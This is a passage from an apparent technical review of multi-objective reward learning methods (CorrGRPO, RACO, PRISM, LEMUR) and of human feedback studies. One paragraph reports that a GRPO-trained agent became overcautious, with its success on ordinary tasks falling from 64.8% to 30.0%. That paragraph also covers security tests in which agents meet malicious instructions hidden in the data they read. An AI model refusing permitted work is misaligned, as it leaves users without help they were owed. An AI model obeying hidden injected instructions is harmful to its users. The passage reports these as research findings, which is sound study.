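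Discounting a nearly mastered objective is reasonable for format but risky for safety. Suppose 99% of responses are safe and the average helpfulness score is 50%. In a group of 16 with one unsafe response, GDPO gives that response −3.87 for safety. If the response is also in the helpful half, it gets 1 for helpfulness, for a total of −2.87, so training strongly discourages it. With the discount, the total is $0.01\times(-3.87)+0.5\times 1=0.46$, so training encourages it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not guarantee that a model will keep meeting objectives it has already achieved.

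A more explicit way to set priorities is to make one reward conditional on another. Liu and colleagues found that giving a hard objective a larger weight often failed to make a policy prioritize it over an easy one. They had more success giving the easy reward only to responses that passed a threshold on the hard objective. Under this rule, short answers in the table would earn their point only if they were correct, and only response 1 would have a positive advantage. The developer has to decide the order of priority before training.

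### CorrGRPO: changing the size of each update

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the sum and change what GRPO divides it by. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the covariances between its parts, so a reward with a wide range dominates GRPO's denominator. Hu and colleagues replace the covariances with correlations, which do not depend on range:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_l (R_{l,i}-\bar R_l)}{\sqrt{\sum_l\sum_m \rho_{lm}}}.$$

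Here $R_{l,i}$ is reward $l$ for response $i$, $\bar R_l$ is the group's average for that reward, and $\rho_{lm}$ is the correlation between rewards $l$ and $m$ within the group. The denominator is larger when the rewards rise and fall together, so the policy changes less than when they conflict.

In the four-response example, correctness and shortness have a correlation of −0.58, and the denominator is 0.92. Responses 1, 2 and 3 each get an advantage of 0.27, and response 4 gets −0.82. These three stay tied because CorrGRPO multiplies every GRPO advantage in a group by the same positive number. This changes how much each prompt counts relative to other prompts, but not the ranking of responses to any one prompt. A reward with a wide range also still dominates the numerator.

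The reported gains are large for such a change. Hu and colleagues trained coding models of four sizes on 2,641 programming problems with seven rewards, including whether the program ran, whether it passed all the tests and how fast it was. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks.

| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | **28.1%** |
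| 1.5 billion | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | **36.4%** |
| 3 billion | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | **45.6%** |
| 7 billion | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | **51.5%** |

On the benchmark that matched the training data, the largest model solved 24.1% of 228 problems with CorrGRPO and 16.2% with GDPO, a difference of 18 problems. On a separate tool-calling benchmark, CorrGRPO's average was 1.1 to 3.9 points above GRPO's.

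The security tests come closest to a real conflict. A software agent had to complete a user's task and ignore malicious instructions hidden in the data it read, earning one point for each. An agent can stay safe by refusing to act, but then it doesn't complete the task. With GRPO, a model with 7 billion parameters became overcautious on a benchmark it had not trained on, and its success rate without attacks fell from 64.8% to 30.0%, compared with 59.8% with CorrGRPO. On the benchmark used for training, 1.3% of attacks succeeded with CorrGRPO and 0.3% with GRPO.

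It is unclear whether the correlations produce these gains. CorrGRPO changes GRPO in two ways. It stops dividing by the spread of the rewards, and it starts dividing by a measure of their agreement. With a single reward, the new denominator is 1, so CorrGRPO reduces to GRPO without the division, which only subtracts the average. The main comparisons include GRPO and, for coding, GDPO, but not GRPO without the division, which would separate the effects of the two changes.

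In most of these experiments, a program computes the rewards by running tests, counting words or matching a tool call against a reference. The results show how to optimise a trade-off between known rewards, but provide no evidence about how to infer objectives from people who disagree. A developer who has already fitted reward models to Ana and Ben would face the same choices about normalisation, and would also risk amplifying errors in those models. If Ben doesn't care which response in a group he gets, normalising rewards within that group makes small errors in his reward model look like a strong preference.

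### RACO: separate feedback without reward models

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. It scores each response by how much the policy's log-probability for that response has changed from the starting model, multiplied by a constant, and uses these scores in the Bradley–Terry loss. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends DPO to several objectives. Its method, RACO, keeps a separate set of comparisons and a separate DPO loss for each objective.

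The simplest way to combine the losses is a weighted sum, but a step that reduces the sum can raise one of the losses. Suppose the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest, is (1, 0) for helpfulness and (−0.6, 0.8) for harmlessness, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The gradient of the sum is then (0.68, 0.16). A small step against it lowers the helpfulness loss at a rate of 0.68 but raises the harmlessness loss at a rate of 0.28.

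RACO builds on conflict-averse gradient descent, a 2021 method that searches near the weighted step for the one that most improves whichever objective gains least. A constant $c$ limits how far the new step can be from the weighted gradient, as a fraction of that gradient's length. With $c=0.4$, the corrected gradient in the example is about (0.51, 0.38). The helpfulness loss now falls at a rate of 0.51, and the harmlessness loss stays almost level.

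The correction is a mixture of the objectives' gradients, and it can favour the objective that the user considers less important too strongly. RACO therefore caps each objective's share of the correction at its weight. For example, if the shares are 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness, and harmlessness has a weight of 0.2, clipping leaves the first share at 0.3 and reduces the second to 0.2. Harmlessness then accounts for 40% of the mixture instead of 70%. RACO then rescales the correction to its original length. In the numerical example, the whole correction points along the harmlessness gradient, so clipping and rescaling change nothing.

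Chen and colleagues prove that if RACO converges, it reaches a point where the weighted total loss is flat and no small step improves every objective at once. The conflict correction therefore does not lead training away from the user's weights. But this gives RACO no theoretical advantage over ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss, because wherever that loss is flat, no small step can improve every objective. The bound on RACO's speed is also weaker than the one for ordinary descent, by a factor of $1/(1-c^2)$, or 1.19 at $c=0.4$. Any benefit over plain weighting therefore has to be shown in experiments. A second theorem shows that, with two objectives, a clipped step is guaranteed to reduce the weighted loss at least as much as an unclipped one.

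### Results on summaries and safety

Chen and colleagues first trained models to summarise Reddit posts. People had judged which of two summaries was better, and the researchers labelled the shorter one as more concise. The two labels conflicted on 60% of the 92,858 examples. RACO had the best trade-off between quality and conciseness for both models tested. When quality had 80% of the weight, all three methods improved quality on the Llama model, but only RACO also improved conciseness.

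This result rests on a narrow measure. For each held-out pair, the researchers calculated how strongly the policy favoured the summary that won on each objective, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the labels conflict, the two figures add up to 1, because favouring one summary means disfavouring the other. A method can therefore beat another on both objectives only by doing better on pairs where the labels agree. RACO also did better on quality and faithfulness when two judge models scored newly written summaries of 2,000 posts, which is stronger evidence about what the policies produce.

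GPT-5.1 compared responses from four models on safety, with instructions to put harmlessness first. When helpfulness had 80% of the weight, RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons against each of the two baselines. At lower helpfulness weights, its win rate fell below 50% in six cases, with a low of 43%. Chen and colleagues explain that the baselines sometimes became slightly more harmless but much less helpful, a trade-off that a judge prioritising harmlessness would favour.

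### What a developer gives up without reward models

Chen and colleagues object that reward models add complexity and can distort the weights that users specify. They are right about the added complexity. RACO needs no separate reward model and no new responses during training, so a developer can run it on an existing dataset.

The second is only partly right, because separate DPO losses have different units just as separate reward models do. If 15% of Ben's labels are wrong, the best-fitting score gaps shrink whether the scores come from a reward model or from the policy's own probabilities.

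Weighted DPO losses can also bring back the problems of pooling. Suppose quality has a weight of 0.8, conciseness has 0.2, and the two labels conflict on a pair. The weighted loss for that pair is lowest when the policy's scores imply an 80% chance that the higher-quality summary wins, as it would be with a pooled dataset in which 80% of labels favoured that summary. When all the objectives use the same pairs, the weighted loss therefore combines conflicting labels as pooling does, and the Borda result applies under the conditions given earlier. RACO takes a different path but has the same flat points. A sum of separately learned rewards could instead account for how much better one summary is and how much shorter the other is.

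RACO's main disadvantage is that it learns only from recorded pairs, while a reward model can score responses that the policy has just written. After a developer corrects Ben's reward model, the model can also rescore old responses, as LEMUR does with its replay buffer. Scoring new responses matters most when training takes the policy far from the recorded data, although a reward model also needs fresh labels there, as the Pong example showed.

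Chen and colleagues compared RACO only with other offline methods that train directly on comparisons. Their results support correcting gradient conflicts in these methods, but do not show that dropping reward models gives developers better trade-offs.

### Policies that users can steer

The method by Liang and colleagues, PRISM, lets the developer change the weights after training. It trains one policy for each reward, plus a negative policy that learns to produce responses that fail on any of them. All the policies share one language model, and a short learned prefix tells the model which policy to follow. To choose each word, PRISM adds up the policies' logits, the raw scores from which a language model computes its word probabilities:

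$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}.$$

Here $z_k^{+}$ comes from the policy for reward $k$ and $z^{-}$ from the negative policy. The weights $\alpha_k$ and $\gamma$ can vary as long as $\sum_k\alpha_k-\gamma=1$.

For example, suppose the helpful policy starts a response with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 40%, while the safe policy starts with "Sure" 20% of the time and "Sorry" 80%. With equal weights and no negative policy, the combined policy starts with "Sure" 38% of the time. With 80% of the weight on the helpful policy, this rises to 51%.

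PRISM keeps the rewards separate during training, but its target is close to that of a weighted sum. If each policy optimally balances its own reward against staying near a reference model, it gives a response a probability proportional to $\mu e^{\eta R_k}$, where $\mu$ is the reference model's probability, $R_k$ is the reward and $\eta$ controls how far the policy may drift from the reference model. Multiplying these policies with exponents $\alpha_k$ that sum to 1 gives $\mu e^{\eta\sum_k\alpha_kR_k}$, which is the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards. Only the negative policy changes this target, by adding a penalty for doing badly on any single objective. In practice the match is approximate because PRISM combines the policies word by word instead of over whole responses.

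PRISM's main benefits should therefore be easier training and adjustable weights. On science questions, Liang and colleagues report a combined score of 62.7 for one small model with PRISM, compared with 45.0 for the best alternative. Most of the gain came from more answers being in the required format. On the harder benchmark, 81% of PRISM's answers were in that format, compared with at most 28% for the other methods, while accuracy was 33.0% against 30.8%. For a second model, they report a gain of 8.0 points, but the individual scores they list imply a gain of about 2.6. For the third, the gain was 0.6 points.

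The differences were also small on other tasks. PRISM scored 1.3 points higher than GDPO on one measure of tool-calling accuracy and 0.2 lower on another. On helpfulness and harmlessness, it had the highest scores on all three test sets, with average leads of 0.04 to 0.15 points over the best alternative. Replacing the separate positive policies with a shared one lowered tool-calling accuracy by 0.9 points on one measure and 1.8 on the other, so keeping the policies separate seems to help a little.

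Liang and colleagues tested the adjustable weights on tool calling with rewards for correctness, format and length. They gave each reward in turn a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. Each quality was highest when its own weight was highest, with correctness peaking at 31.5% and correct format at 98.1%. The weights therefore change behaviour in the intended direction, but three settings are too few to determine how smoothly behaviour changes between them or how wide a range users can reach.

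Like LEMUR's policy set, a steerable policy offers a choice of trade-offs, but it doesn't need a separate network for each one. For every word, PRISM still has to run the shared model once for each reward and once more for the negative policy. With three rewards, that is four times the computation of an ordinary model, although doing the runs in parallel limits the delay.

*MO-ODPO* (2025) avoids this extra computation by writing the weights into the prompt. During training, the policy sees many different weightings, and separate reward models score pairs of its new responses. The response with the higher weighted total becomes the preferred one in a DPO update. The method combines DPO's simpler training with fresh labels from the reward models, and the finished policy runs once per word like an ordinary language model. However, the user has less direct control than with PRISM, because the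 weights affect behaviour only as far as the policy has learned to follow them.

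## Feedback from real people

Learning separate rewards from human feedback requires people to judge one objective at a time, answer consistently and finish before they lose patience. Scripted teachers meet all three requirements by design. There is less evidence about whether people can meet them, and much of it comes from fields other than robotics.

### LEMUR's trial with people

Two of LEMUR's authors replaced the scripted teachers on MO-Cheetah. One had written instructions to prefer fast forward motion, and the other to prefer calm, low-effort motion. Adikari and colleagues showed both teachers the same pairs of 50-step clips as looping videos. The teachers could choose a clip, call the two equal or skip the pair as incomparable. Each answered 200 questions over eight sessions in under 30 minutes, an average of less than nine seconds per question. After each session, the algorithm updated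 the reward models and trained the policies for 60,000 steps.

For comparison, the researchers also trained one policy on each teacher's labels alone. The robot trained for speed took long, bounding strides, while the other moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. The researchers present one gait from LEMUR's policy set and describe it as balanced between the two preferences. These results are qualitative and are based on pictures of the robot's movement.

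The trial shows that half an hour of a person's time can be enough to train a recognisable gait, even with fewer labels than in any of LEMUR's simulated experiments. But each of the two contrasting gaits came from ordinary training on one teacher's labels, so only the compromise gait is evidence about LEMUR. The trial also didn't include a policy trained on the pooled labels, so we can't tell whether separate reward models helped.

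The two authors who acted as teachers also knew the method and judged by assigned goals instead of their own. Judging on someone else's behalf can be hard. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators compared chatbot responses from another user's perspective. Two people agreed 94% of the time on ordinary prompts but only 40% on prompts personalised for that user, although the second figure comes from a small sample and varied widely. "Prefer fast motion" is a much simpler instruction, so the teachers' answers were probably cleaner than those of operators with mixed feelings.

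### Agreement on single criteria

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends asking separate questions when a response has both strengths and weaknesses, because people otherwise judge by whichever quality stands out at the time. If this were the main source of disagreement, people should agree more about single criteria than about overall preference.

Data from *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allow a rough check. Ten professional designers, in two groups of five, compared images from four AI models. One group judged style and the other judged how well each image matched its written description. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for random ones. The last column gives the chance that two designers order a pair of images the same way, $(1+\tau)/2$.

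| Group | Criterion | Kendall's $\tau$ | Two designers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Overall preference | 0.159 | 58% |
| Style | Mood and tone | 0.147 | 57% |
| Style | Visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 56% |
| Style | Typographic craft | 0.119 | 56% |
| Style | Colour harmony | 0.103 | 55% |
| Description | Overall preference | 0.163 | 58% |
| Description | Correct text | 0.224 | 61% |
| Description | Spatial accuracy | 0.182 | 59% |
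| Description | Colour accuracy | 0.144 | 57% |

The designers agreed slightly less about each style criterion than about overall preference. They agreed most about whether the requested text appeared correctly, which they could check against the prompt. The differences are small and the prompts varied, but other work shows a similar pattern. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), detailed instructions brought an AI judge of clinical answers closer to experts on correctness but further from them on relevance. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) improved agreement between annotators by telling them to focus on major errors and omissions.

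Narrow questions seem to help most when the answers can be checked. If a developer collects separate feedback on colour harmony, that feedback may still mix several people's conflicting tastes.

The designers' work was also expensive. Each spent 13 to 16 hours, at about 24 seconds per comparison, including reading the prompts. At their average pay of about $90 an hour, a comparison cost roughly 60 cents.

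### Does a liked answer score well on everything?

Separate streams are useful only if their labels differ. People often let their general impression of something affect how they rate each of its qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) reports a pronounced halo effect when outsiders rated conversations about films. Their scores for the recommendations, the interaction and the system's competence merged into a single judgement of quality. If Ben's smoothness labels mostly record whether he liked a clip, the "smoothness" model learns his overall preference, and changing its weight gives the developer little control over smoothness.

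Speech judgements give a more encouraging result. In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked Japanese listeners to compare two Japanese versions of an English recording. The listeners first chose the better version overall, then judged the speaker's voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults separately. The majority verdict on a single dimension was a tie 55% of the time, ranging from 25% for emotion to 88% for audio faults, so the listeners evidently did not just repeat their overall choice for every dimension.

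Summing the five sets of votes with equal weights predicted the overall majority in 93% of English–Japanese comparisons and 83% of English–Spanish ones. A more flexible model that could weight the dimensions unequally did no better on the Japanese data. This suggests criterion labels can replace an overall preference without losing much. However, the listeners gave their overall verdict first and may have used the later answers to justify it. The researchers also built many pairs to differ in a particular dimension, which probably produced more ties on the others.

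A model can predict the majority's choice well and still miss disagreement among listeners. In the Japanese test set, 42% of comparisons with three listeners ended in a two-to-one split. The dissenter may have heard the same differences as the others but cared more about one of them, and an equal-weight sum of everyone's votes cannot represent that.

The labels for a similar test on chatbots already exist. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref's annotators gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, as well as an overall preference.

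### Several criteria on a real robot

Torne and colleagues also tested whether criterion labels like those from their toast task lead to better robots. They added three other tasks, for which they supplied the criteria themselves. The comparison method used the same kind of policy training, but its labels recorded only which attempt was better overall. It used about as many labels, except on the shorts task, where matching the number would have cost too much.

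| Task | Pairs judged by criterion | Success with criterion labels | Success with overall labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 325 | 94% | 77% |
| Plate toast | 295 | 70% | 10% |
| Fold shorts | 239 | 55% | 30% |
| Put a cube in a chosen bowl | 250 | 81% | 19% |

The averages are 75% and 34%, from 20 attempts per method on each task. The overall-preference method did worse even though it used more human time, since both methods got the same number of labels and a criterion label takes less time to collect.

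The cube task exaggerates the difference, because each bowl was a criterion and a person could direct the robot to a bowl by raising that bowl's target score. This is not possible with a single overall score. Without that task, the averages are 73% and 39%. In a simulated task of putting two objects in the right boxes, the difference was within the margin of error, with 84% success using criterion labels and 79% using the same number of overall labels.

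These results support asking about each criterion separately more than they support training separate reward models. Torne and colleagues fitted one model that takes the name of a criterion as input, so what it learns about "fast" can also apply to "speed". They then trained a policy that takes a target score for each criterion, so the trade-off can still be changed after training. The experiment therefore changes both how people give feedback and how the policy uses it. Three of the four researchers also worked on collecting the preferences, so the labels may be better than those from annotators new to the task.

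Asking people for feedback throughout training lets them shift their attention to new faults. On the shorts task, annotators first focused on whether the robot completed each fold, and later on wrinkles and final alignment. LEMUR's human teachers could not do this because all the questions they answered came from early exploration.

### Separating disagreement from error

Repeating a question helps distinguish a person who disagrees with others from one who answers unreliably. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten participants judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

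If each person has a fixed preference but flips her answer at random with probability $e$, her two answers match with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$. A match rate of 68% implies $e = 20\%$, above the 15% maximum in LEMUR's noise test. The sample is small, so the true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%. Some participants may also have changed their minds or switched to "about the same", neither of which is a random flip.

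A developer can use self-agreement to estimate how much people really disagree. Let $a$ be the rate at which people repeat their own answers, and $s$ the share of pairs on which two people's underlying preferences match. If everyone slips at the same rate, the two people's answers agree with probability

$$b = sa + (1-s)(1-a).$$

For example, suppose two people agree on 58% of pairs and each repeats her own answer 68% of the time. Then $s$ is 72%, so they really disagree on 28% of pairs, although their labels differ on 42%. If each always repeated her own answer, all 42% would be real disagreement.

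In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of robot behaviour in social situations, participants answered questions about the same 20 scenarios more than once. The researchers then weighted each person's answers by how consistent they were. This limits the influence of careless annotators, but it also reduces the influence of people who find the choices close. Keeping the consistency estimate separate from the policy weights would avoid the second effect.

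Zhu and colleagues looked for camps among their designers without repeating questions. The five designers split three to two on 47% of pairs and agreed unanimously on 17%, whereas random answers would give 62.5% and 6%. They also counted cycles, in which a majority prefers image A to B, B to C and C to A. Cycles occurred on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% for random rankings. They conclude that the designers weakly shared one order of preference and that their disagreements came from individual noise rather than camps.

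The cycle test cannot rule out two groups of designers with different preferences. If three designers share one ranking and two share another, the three win every vote and no cycle appears. The positive average agreement is evidence against nearly equal groups with opposite rankings, but there could still be groups whose rankings partly agree. A better test would check whether the same designers agree with each other from one prompt to the next.

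### When people accept more than one answer

A forced choice can also create conflict between people who would be content with the same answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three participants saw each prompt with three AI-written responses. They marked each response acceptable or not, with a reason, and could accept all three or none.

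Of the 107 prompts, 85 (79%) had at least two responses that two or more of the three participants accepted. A rule that keeps only one response would discard the others. For instance, on a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a response with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. When Chua and colleagues required unanimous acceptance, the share of prompts with at least two accepted responses fell to 21.5%.

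The 79% figure is weaker evidence of shared views than it appears. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted responses independently at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses accepted by a majority, so the figure mainly reflects how often people accepted responses. The researchers also report that response A won on 57 prompts and C on only 14, although majorities accepted A on 79 prompts and C on 73. But 44 prompts had no unique winner, so the win counts depend on the rule for breaking ties.

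Even so, people's general willingness to accept several answers matters to a developer. Participants accepted more than one response in 70% of cases, which a forced choice would have hidden. Ana may prefer Sprint and Ben may prefer Walk, while both accept Canter. Asking which gaits they accept could help them choose from a policy set, though it would not show how strongly each prefers their favourite.

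### What a decisive user study would need

A decisive study would recruit people who did not design the method and have them judge by their own preferences. Researchers could pair participants who choose opposite clips on a short screening test, then collect the same total number of comparisons from each pair, say 400. They could then compare the three versions from the simulated experiment proposed earlier, training the pooled reward model on all 400 comparisons and each separate model on 200. Repeating some questions a few days later would show how much of each pair's conflict is real and how much comes from participants answering inconsistently.

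The participants should then judge the resulting gaits without knowing which method produced them. Each could pick the gait she would want for her own robot and mark every gait she would accept. The pair would also have to agree on one gait for a shared robot.

If 65% of people preferred the result of separate learning to that of pooling, the researchers would need about 85 independent judgements for an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. Each pair of people would give two judgements, but these would not be fully independent because both people's labels trained the same policies, so the study would need at least 43 pairs. LEMUR's training runs took three to five hours on one GPU, so training all three versions once for each pair would take roughly 500 GPU-hours, which many laboratories can afford.
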